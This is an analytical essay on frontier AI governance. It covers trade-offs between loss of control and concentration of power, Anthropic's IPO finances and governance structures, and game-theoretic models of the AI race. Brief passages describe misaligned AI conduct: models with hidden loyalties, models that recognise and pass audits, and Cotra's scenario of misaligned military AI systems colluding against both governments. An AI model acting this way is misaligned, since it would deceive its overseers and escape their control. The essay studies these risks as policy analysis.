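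Developers could try to align AI with the law or a set of principles, so that it refused to help anyone seize power. Taken far enough, this would give AI the final say over people, which is one form of loss of control. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* covers a December 2026 dispute about this. Critics accuse some AI developers of "handoverism", or planning to let AI systems take charge because no person deserves so much power. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI both reject that goal. Barak wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AI to monitor other AI. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. Zvi thinks every alternative to handover is unstable or at least as bad, unless people decline to build superintelligence.

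Zvi's choice is too stark for the systems that exist now. A model that refuses to help with a coup has a veto over one kind of act, and its developers can still correct it or switch it off. The difficulty grows as people let AI make more decisions and become less able to judge whether its refusals are right.

### Five measures and their effects

Several common proposals would reduce one danger and increase the other.

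| Measure | Effect on loss of control | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| One central project | Mostly helps: no domestic race, but one mistake could affect everybody | Makes it much worse: one leadership holds the strongest AI |
| Strict limits on who may train frontier models | Helps: fewer careless developers and easier inspection | Makes it worse: officials choose who may build AI |
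| Open-weight release | Makes it worse: nobody can recall the model or enforce its safeguards | Helps if the model is near the frontier and people can afford to run it |
| Secrecy against theft | Helps: developers can delay without thieves carrying on | Makes it worse if the secrecy also hides what the models can do |
| Slower progress by the leaders | Helps: more time for safety work | Mixed: the leader gains less over others, but an autocracy may catch up |

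A central project would let its managers wait for safety results without worrying about a domestic competitor. OpenAI's founders considered something like it in 2017, when the last entry in Brockman's timetable was a government project, followed by question marks. But the project would already bring an elected leader and an AI company together, so they would no longer need to conspire. Nobody outside the project would have a comparable model to check its work, either. A central project makes sense mainly to those who think loss of control is both likely and close.

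Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and investor, takes the opposite view in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many developers to check one another's systems. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much safer than one, and that open-weight models add protection. He would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement about remedies therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

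As long as frontier models need so many chips, officials can enforce limits on training by inspecting a small number of large data centres and leaving everybody else alone. If training became much cheaper, they would have to watch many more people, and the surveillance would start to resemble the tyranny that Suleyman feared. Even narrow limits let officials favour some companies over others. A president could approve a friendly company and keep a critical one waiting. The approved companies would also face fewer new competitors.

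Open-weight release also protects people less than it seems to. Anyone may download the model, but only someone with a great many chips can run millions of copies. A developer can also publish an older model and keep its newest one for itself. Naam's best argument for open release is that the owners of hospitals and power stations need capable AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. They could also get that help from a closed model, if its developer were willing to provide it and they were willing to depend on that developer.

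Christiano argues for secrecy because holding back a model for safety achieves little if it leaks or is stolen in the meantime. In an interview that Zvi discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said there was a good chance of this happening to a very powerful model or the techniques for building it. Better security would therefore make restraint more effective, but it could also leave only a dozen people knowing what the model can do, and those people would have an opportunity to misuse it.

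Developers can avoid part of this conflict by securing a model's parameters while still publishing its test results, describing how the company uses it internally and letting employees speak to regulators. Some conflict remains, because publishing details of how a model gained a new ability could help others copy it.

The effect of slowing the leaders depends on how much the followers learn from them. Kokotajlo wants the law to make the largest companies move resources from autonomous AI development to serving customers and medical research. He argues that this would slow China too, because much of its progress depends on American progress. If a leader with a six-month advantage works at half speed for a year, a rival that keeps its usual pace catches up. But if half of the rival's progress depends on the leader's, the rival slows to three-quarters speed and is still three months behind at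 the end of the year.

Democracies could therefore lose some but not all of their lead over an autocracy. Within a democracy, a slowdown would give the leading company less power over everyone else, unless the company slowed only its releases and kept improving its models in private. A joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from new competitors.

### Measures that help with both

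Outside auditors can use many of the same methods to look for hidden loyalties and dangerous goals, since in both cases they are searching for behaviour that the model doesn't ordinarily show. They could examine the training data, check who changed it and study the model's inner workings. This takes far more access than testing the finished product, which is an argument for embedding evaluators in the company.

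An audit's usefulness depends on the response to it. The accord that Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen objects that the accord gives no public authority the right to receive the reports or impose sanctions. A government auditor would partly answer this objection, but an auditor who answers only to the president is poorly placed to report a model that is secretly loyal to the president. Reports should therefore also go to a legislature or court. Even then, passing an audit would give limited assurance about a model that can recognise a test.

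Published rules for model behaviour would let outsiders compare what a company promised with what its model does. A rule might require the model to refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive and the head of government, evade elections or build a hidden loyalty into another model. The rule would have to cover the models that staff use internally, because those are usually the most capable. The same rules could also require a model to accept correction and never conceal its actions, which would reduce the risk of losing control of it.

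The main weakness is that the company writes the rules and can train another version without them. Unless somebody can check every version in use, the rules are another of Madison's "parchment barriers". Some cases would also be hard to judge. In a disputed election, for example, both sides may claim to be defending the constitution, and a model that refuses to help either could still favour whoever already holds office.

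Shared access addresses the advantage of having a model before everyone else. Hadshar proposes giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a legislature or court could scrutinise an executive that uses it. Companies could also give access to auditors and outside safety researchers, who might notice problems the developer missed. Shared access would be especially useful against a plot between a president and a company, because people outside the plot would have comparable tools.

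Giving more people access to a model also creates more opportunities to steal it, although a company can provide access without handing over the model's parameters. The company can also withdraw access, so the law would have to guarantee access for the bodies that check the government. If the shared model is misaligned, the president, the legislature and the courts will all be relying on the same faulty model. Using models from separate developers would not necessarily solve this. Cotra warns that severely misaligned systems in the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. At least some of the people who check the AI would therefore need ways to do so without its help.

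## What do revenue and investors ask of the companies?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its stock-market debut was the largest on record and raised $81.3 billion from the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). About $2 billion went to existing shareholders and the rest to Anthropic. Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) points out that several of the seven sell the chips and cloud services that Anthropic will spend the money on. If Anthropic slowed down, these suppliers could lose both sales and the value of their shares.

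### Revenue and computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Its annualised run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier.

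Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, objects that nobody has formally audited the 2026 results. Most of the revenue Anthropic has ever earned falls in that unaudited period, because its 2025 revenue was only $4.6 billion. Companies often list with unaudited figures for the current year, so the lack of an audit is not a sign of wrongdoing.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. In October an unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had reported almost $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. The two companies were about level at the end of September if Axios was right, but OpenAI was well behind if Reuters' source was right.

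Anthropic has also committed to about $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Amazon is to receive at least $110 billion by April 2036. Under another deal, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Musk's company therefore earns money from computers that run a competitor's models. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that figure is now a year old.

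### What a delay would cost

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. As a rough estimate for Anthropic, 90 days of bills come to about $17 billion if the $70.7 billion falls due evenly over the year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sales brought in about $105 billion more. Anthropic could pay those bills even if every customer stopped paying, which delaying one new model would not cause.

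The lost growth is harder to estimate. Suppose the run rate would have kept rising by $10 billion a month, but the delay holds it at $81 billion. Over three months, Anthropic would lose about $5 billion of revenue, and its run rate would end up $30 billion lower than it would have been without the delay. This assumption is pessimistic because customers could still buy more of the existing models.

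The later commitments put more pressure on the company than the next quarter's bills. If the remaining $830 billion were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $83 billion a year for computing, slightly more than its run rate in October. Some contracts run until 2045, so the annual figure may be lower, but the company also has to pay its staff and will probably need more chips. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) notes that most of the computing agreements cannot be cancelled. A delay of a few months would therefore strain Anthropic's finances much less than several years of slow growth.

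Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on how fast it grows. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. If a delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales.

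### Customers and staff

A developer has little time to earn back these costs while its model is the best available. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by 47% in the third. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expects growth to recover because he considers Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, clearly the best model for now. OpenAI released Astra in the last month of the quarter, so it can explain only a little of the slowdown, and Zvi notes that demand may also be seasonal. Still, OpenAI reportedly told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra's launch. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its cheaper models and may cut them again.

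Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year at the end of September, which should make it easier to refuse any one of them. But The New Republic reports that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provided about a fifth of its revenue. Both build their own AI and could move some of their work to it.

Staff also have a lot of money at stake. The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Dario Amodei has about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so each one-dollar fall in the share price costs him about $245 million on paper. He wrote in January that all the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what he would gain personally, but wanting to fund good causes is also a reason to want a high share price. Thousands of employees have become millionaires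 on paper, and many of them help decide whether a model is ready.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors, states that its board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

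NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if the share price suffers. The company also warns that its safety commitments could slow it down against rivals. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that a costly delay surprised them, but they do not commit the company to any delay. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its public purpose.

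Other passages show how much of the business depends on speed. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic's central plan is for its models to do more of the work of building their successors, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". Lawyers write risk warnings to cover almost anything that might go wrong, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that Anthropic expects this. The plan to automate its own research is better evidence that the business depends on speed, because the company presents it as the way it will make money.

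Directors of a benefit corporation may put safety before profit but rarely have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between the two, not members of the public whom a model might harm. In a listed company, those shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. A company can also give up the status. Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024, as CNBC later reported.

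### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. It should have five trustees, who elect their own successors, but in October 2026 it had four: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Zvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They can take outside advice, but in a dispute over whether a model had been tested adequately, they would rely heavily on the company's own researchers.

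Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who hope for a job at the company have a reason not to antagonise its management.

The trustees can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The original design let them choose only one of five, rising to three over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The Trust has used this power, but not always fully. In early October, loops found that the Trust had left one of its four seats empty since May (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). That split the board evenly between the Trust's three directors and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The Trust could have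 gained a majority at any time by filling the seat.

The Trust has less power over individual models. Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But Sharma points out that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other developers already create most of the danger. This check is useful because competition makes that argument the most tempting one. For other decisions, the Trust has to work through its directors, who could delay a release or dismiss Amodei. Outsiders would probably never know if trustees had privately talked management out of something.

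Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, however many new shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can decide. The employees' special shares give most of the votes to those who have pledged stock to charity, and anyone who joins a rival loses theirs. Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. That would give Anthropic's staff a formal way to help do what OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when they overruled their board by threatening to leave.

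Public investors have much less influence. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) explains that the founders' share lapses only after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days and another 450 days have passed, unless a large majority of the founders give it up sooner. Even then, taking back the Trust's seats would require 85% of the ordinary shares. These rules protect a safety decision from impatient shareholders, but they also protect the founders if they want to rush. Outside shareholders cannot easily hold the trustees to their duties either. Sharma notes that shareholders must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before they can sue to enforce the trust agreement.

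None of these arrangements protects Anthropic from its creditors. The Business Times notes that lenders own no shares but can negotiate reporting duties, vetoes and conditions that trigger penalties. The founders can outvote all the public shareholders, but that doesn't release Anthropic from Google's revenue targets or the rent on the chips.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI reorganised its business as a benefit corporation in October 2025 and renamed its non-profit parent the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, so on paper it has more control than Anthropic's Trust. Its safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own rules would allow it. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could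 have challenged the reorganisation. It also agreed that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions, which is a stricter duty than the balance Anthropic's directors must strike.

The arrangement's main weakness is that almost the same people sat on both boards when it began. A Foundation director who wanted to stop a release would often have been overruling a decision they had helped make for the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the exception and sat only on the Foundation's board.

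OpenAI's non-profit could not make its dismissal of Altman last. It is hard to tell whether the newer committee has made a difference, because when OpenAI holds back a model, outsiders seldom learn whether the committee insisted on it or merely approved what executives had already chosen. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also depends on the company's success for its wealth.

### Does commerce pay for safety or make it dependent on growth?

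Amodei argues that safety and sales support each other. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his view that businesses want models they can understand and easily control, and that such models would also help avoid disaster. Sales would then pay for the frontier safety research and the influence that Anthropic's founders set out to gain.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some support for the idea that commercial income helps a company stay independent. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms with links to hostile governments. A judge called the action unlawful retaliation in August, although an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. A company that depended on the government for most of its income could hardly have afforded to fight. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s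 safety mission under new pressure* notes that selling shares to the public can also reduce Anthropic's dependence on individual backers such as Google and Amazon.

Critics reply that each purchase of computing power commits the company to selling more. Amodei once raised this risk himself, asking Fortune, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" Anthropic's charitable giving now also depends partly on its share price. The company promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which will support philanthropic organisations and perhaps people who lose their jobs to AI. At the offer price, those shares are worth more than $50 billion.

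Both arguments can be true of the same company at different times. Revenue makes it easier to pay for safety work that doesn't interfere with sales, such as hiring researchers. It may also make a long delay harder to accept, because more employees, suppliers and creditors are counting on the next model. Total spending on safety is poor evidence of how much a company prioritizes it, because that spending would rise in any company growing this fast, even if safety received a shrinking share of the computing power.

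That share would be more informative over several years, together with the length of any delays that safety staff requested and management refused. A delay also counts for more if the company is behind its rivals or about to miss a revenue target, since a leader with money to spare gives up little by waiting. If Amodei is right about what customers want, customers should move to, or at least stay with, a developer that has accepted such a delay. The third quarter doesn't show this, because customers seem to have responded mainly to quality and price.

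The redacted contracts could show whether Google's revenue targets make an exception for delays on safety grounds. If they do, Anthropic has protected its ability to wait. If they don't, holding back a model could cost the company up to $30 billion in funding, and the directors would know that when they voted.

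## Why does each company say it cannot slow down alone?

Directors who vote to hold back a model have to believe that the delay will do some good, but many people at the frontier companies doubt that it will if their company acts alone. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

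The argument behind that phrase goes roughly like this:

1. If one company slows down, its rivals will carry on and soon build what it declined to build.
2. A company that falls behind loses its influence over other developers and over governments.
3. The rival that overtakes it will probably be less careful.

By this reasoning, if one company holds back, another takes the lead and builds the same systems, and that company may be more reckless. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes this fear in an essay for TIME, then disputes the arms race comparison it rests on. Anthropic's founders used similar premises to justify their decision to build frontier models.

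### The employees' letter

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. A count from the first evening, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, shows 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). Zvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

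The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought the wording was much too mild. He said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of disaster, somebody would close it immediately.

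The signatories wrote of pressure, which a company can resist if it accepts some sacrifice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) goes further and reports a growing consensus that no company can afford to slow down alone. Taken literally, that is doubtful for a short delay, since Anthropic had enough cash in the autumn to pay 90 days of computing bills several times over. The more serious claim is that slowing down alone would be pointless because a rival would take the company's place.

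In September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI also concluded that companies had to act together. Their statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026) called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Unlike the employees, who had asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, the lawmakers asked the companies to organise one.

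### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the threat of a reckless rival mathematically. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

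Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It compares two results:

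- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, the highest that keeps the follower from overtaking, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

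With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, and winning that way is worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth the same (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it has nothing to gain. If the enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. This is because the follower minds losing less, so the leader can be more careful without being overtaken, even though nobody has found a safer way to build AI.

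According to the formula, believing that rivals are worse itself increases the danger. OpenAI's revenue chief, for example, wrote a memo accusing Anthropic of wanting a small elite to control AI. Such a memo may help win customers, but if staff at both companies come to believe such things about each other, each company will accept more risk to beat the other.

### More teams and more information

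Armstrong and colleagues then let each team's capability fall at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill instead of on cutting precautions. When *µ* and *e* are both 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
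| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many opponents than one.

The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that can see a rival just behind it. Frontier developers publish their test scores and release competing models within weeks of one another, so their situation is closest to the bottom row of the table.

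Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Merging would work in their model of the race, but they assume that a successful AI is good for everybody, apart from the enmity between teams. They leave out the danger of a merged team with nobody to check it.

### What happens if the leader holds back anyway?

The paper finds the point where neither team wants to change its choice. It doesn't consider a leader that commits to a level of safety and accepts that it may lose, but the same payoffs can be used to work out what would happen.

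With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, the follower cuts its own to just under 0.3 and wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 70%. This is the outcome companies warn about. But if the leader commits to complete safety, the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. The follower is more careful because it can now win while taking less risk. In general, the leader's commitment makes the outcome safer only if the leader commits to a safety level above *d*/*e* + *d*, which is 0.6 in this example.

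So one company's restraint can change what gets built, even in a model designed to show how races go wrong. A large sacrifice does good, though a small one may do harm. But this holds only if the follower understands the danger as well as the leader does and has a lead over the third team. If the second and third teams are level, they will race each other and take no precautions, whatever the former leader does.

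Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint can also help because rivals can use a careful company's safety research. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into capability, and a company that puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the value of the company's safety work carries over to the rival. The company should still choose safety, because bringing the likely winner halfway to full safety is worth more than improving its own chance of winning. Grace warns that such models are probably not very good and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice. The benefit also depends on the rival using the research, which it may not do if that would slow it down.

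### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Axios calls the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where neither goes ahead to the one where both do. Grace illustrates it with two sides that can each spend one unit to build weapons. A side that builds alone takes the other's ten units. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

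| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Building leaves A nine units better off whether B waits or builds, so A would build even if it were certain that B would wait. To end this race, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty of more than nine units for building.

Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, in which case both sides lose ten units. A side that builds alone now uses up one unit and has an even chance of winning or losing ten, so it expects to lose one overall. If both build, each expects to lose six.

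| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. A wants to wait if B waits and to build if B builds. A races only because it fears that B will build, so assurance that B will wait can be enough to stop it. If A believes that B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth −10(1 − *q*) and building is worth −*q* − 6(1 − *q*), so waiting is better when *q* is above 80%. Inspectors who could convince each side that the other had stopped would end the race without punishing anyone.

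Which game the companies are in depends on how dangerous the technology is. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a company gains by building alone if the chance of destruction is below 45%, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90% it is a stag hunt, and above 90% neither side should build even if the other does. But as Grace acknowledges, her numbers are made up, and the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of developing AI. If each side loses 100 units from destruction instead of ten, the stag hunt begins at a risk of only about 8%. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover would then be high enough to make the game a stag hunt.

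Companies can also disagree about the risk, and so about which game they are playing. Suppose A puts the chance of destruction at 50%, but B puts it at 5% and will build regardless. Once A realises this, it should build too, because it expects to lose six units if it builds and ten if it waits. One company that thinks the risk is low can therefore keep several that fear it racing. Reassuring A about B's intentions would do little good, because B does intend to build. Somebody would have to convince B of the danger or impose a rule on it.

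Waiting also has financial costs that remain even if rivals promise to wait too. Anthropic, for example, will owe rent on its chips even if every competitor stops on the same day. If the companies' debts and leases lowered each one's payoff from waiting together by two units, building alone would be better again, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Altman said in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Umoh reports that in September he suggested the leading companies were discussing collective action. Both statements fit either game, because in both every player prefers joint restraint to a race. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI would still want to push ahead if it were certain that all its competitors had stopped. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most people assume the comparison holds without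 checking this.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, studied the problem while all three worked at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that cooperate in this sense can go on competing over everything else. Five conditions make it likelier:

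- *High trust*: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: they all gain a lot if everybody cooperates.
- *Low exposure*: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.
- *Shared downside*: they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the stag hunt, if A would lose seven units instead of ten by waiting while B builds, A needs to be only 50% confident that B will wait, instead of 80%. A company can reduce this exposure by slowing down in small steps and taking each one only after its competitors have matched the last. Askell and colleagues recommend a similar approach to openness, in which companies gradually reveal more about their work as others do the same.

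This advice is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues let the teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Askell and colleagues mainly want companies to show how carefully they work. A company may find it hard to show how carefully it works without also revealing how capable it is. To prove it has paused a training run, for example, it might have to disclose the size of the run, which would show competitors how far ahead it is.

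Companies also have more reason to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other repeatedly. A company that breaks an agreement this year may find that nobody cooperates with it next year, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would weaken this effect by making the race more like a single game. A company that expected its models to leave everyone else behind within months would have little reason to fear retaliation. If recursive self-improvement works as its developers hope, cooperation would be easiest to establish before it begins.

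### Does the lead matter as much as companies claim?

Armstrong and colleagues assume the race has a finishing line, after which the winner's AI determines everything that follows. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a race without an end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. Being second is then less serious, because a later company can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to decide. In some industries these advantages outweigh those of being first.

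Anthropic's history shows that a company behind the leader can still have influence. It started well behind OpenAI and caught up within about five years. A delay of a few months need not put a company permanently behind. But Anthropic caught up by building frontier models as fast as it could, so its history is weak evidence about a company that repeatedly held back. And if AI speeds up AI research, a three-month lead could grow until no follower can close it. Companies that expect this have a much better reason to fear falling behind than companies that expect ordinary competition.

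The size of the safer company's lead also matters. In the model, a company that is only slightly ahead has to cut nearly all its precautions to stay there. Winning that way does little good for a company that wanted to lead so that it could be careful.

The argument that someone worse will build it if a company slows down cannot hold in every case. Only one developer can be the most careful, so each of the others has at least one rival that would use the lead more safely. If that rival is next in line, slowing down improves matters. Employees of four competing companies signed a letter about the pressure not to slow down, and many executives at those companies speak as if their own company were the one that must not lose. Some of these executives must be wrong about this, though they might still be right that a less careful company would benefit most from their delay.

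A company deciding whether to wait only has to compare the chance of disaster if it rushes and wins with the chance if it waits and a rival wins under less pressure. It doesn't have to believe that its rivals are especially virtuous. Companies usually talk about how their character differs from their rivals' and leave out how their own speed affects everyone's precautions.

Some safety work may not require a commercial sacrifice. Zvi thinks every frontier developer spends too little on alignment even from a selfish point of view, and that moving resources to it would increase adoption and sales. If he is right, competition could justify refusing only the extra caution that customers won't pay for.

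### Does talk of a race create one?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that the companies are going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, "even selfishly". She argues that the idea of a race is "stickier" than the alternatives, so people keep believing in one even when the incentives don't support it. She doesn't argue that leaders create a race simply by announcing it.

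Askell and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim, warning that needlessly adversarial language about AI development can become self-fulfilling. This could happen in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would build whatever was said. If a rival in a stag hunt holds back only when it is at least 80% confident that the other side will too, a speech that lowers its confidence from 85% to 75% is enough to start a race that neither side wanted. The rival's response then appears to prove the speaker right.

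OpenAI's early history partly fits this pattern. Its founders talked up the threat from Google, but they also had technical reasons to want far more hardware. Such talk probably intensified the race, but the companies would have had strong reasons to compete without it.

### When one company's restraint can spread

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Countries with very different cultures adopted similar limits on some of them without signing a treaty. Early recombinant DNA researchers, who combined genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium and then followed guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence that one company could slow down alone, because the DNA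 researchers acted together and social disapproval or law held back most of the other technologies.

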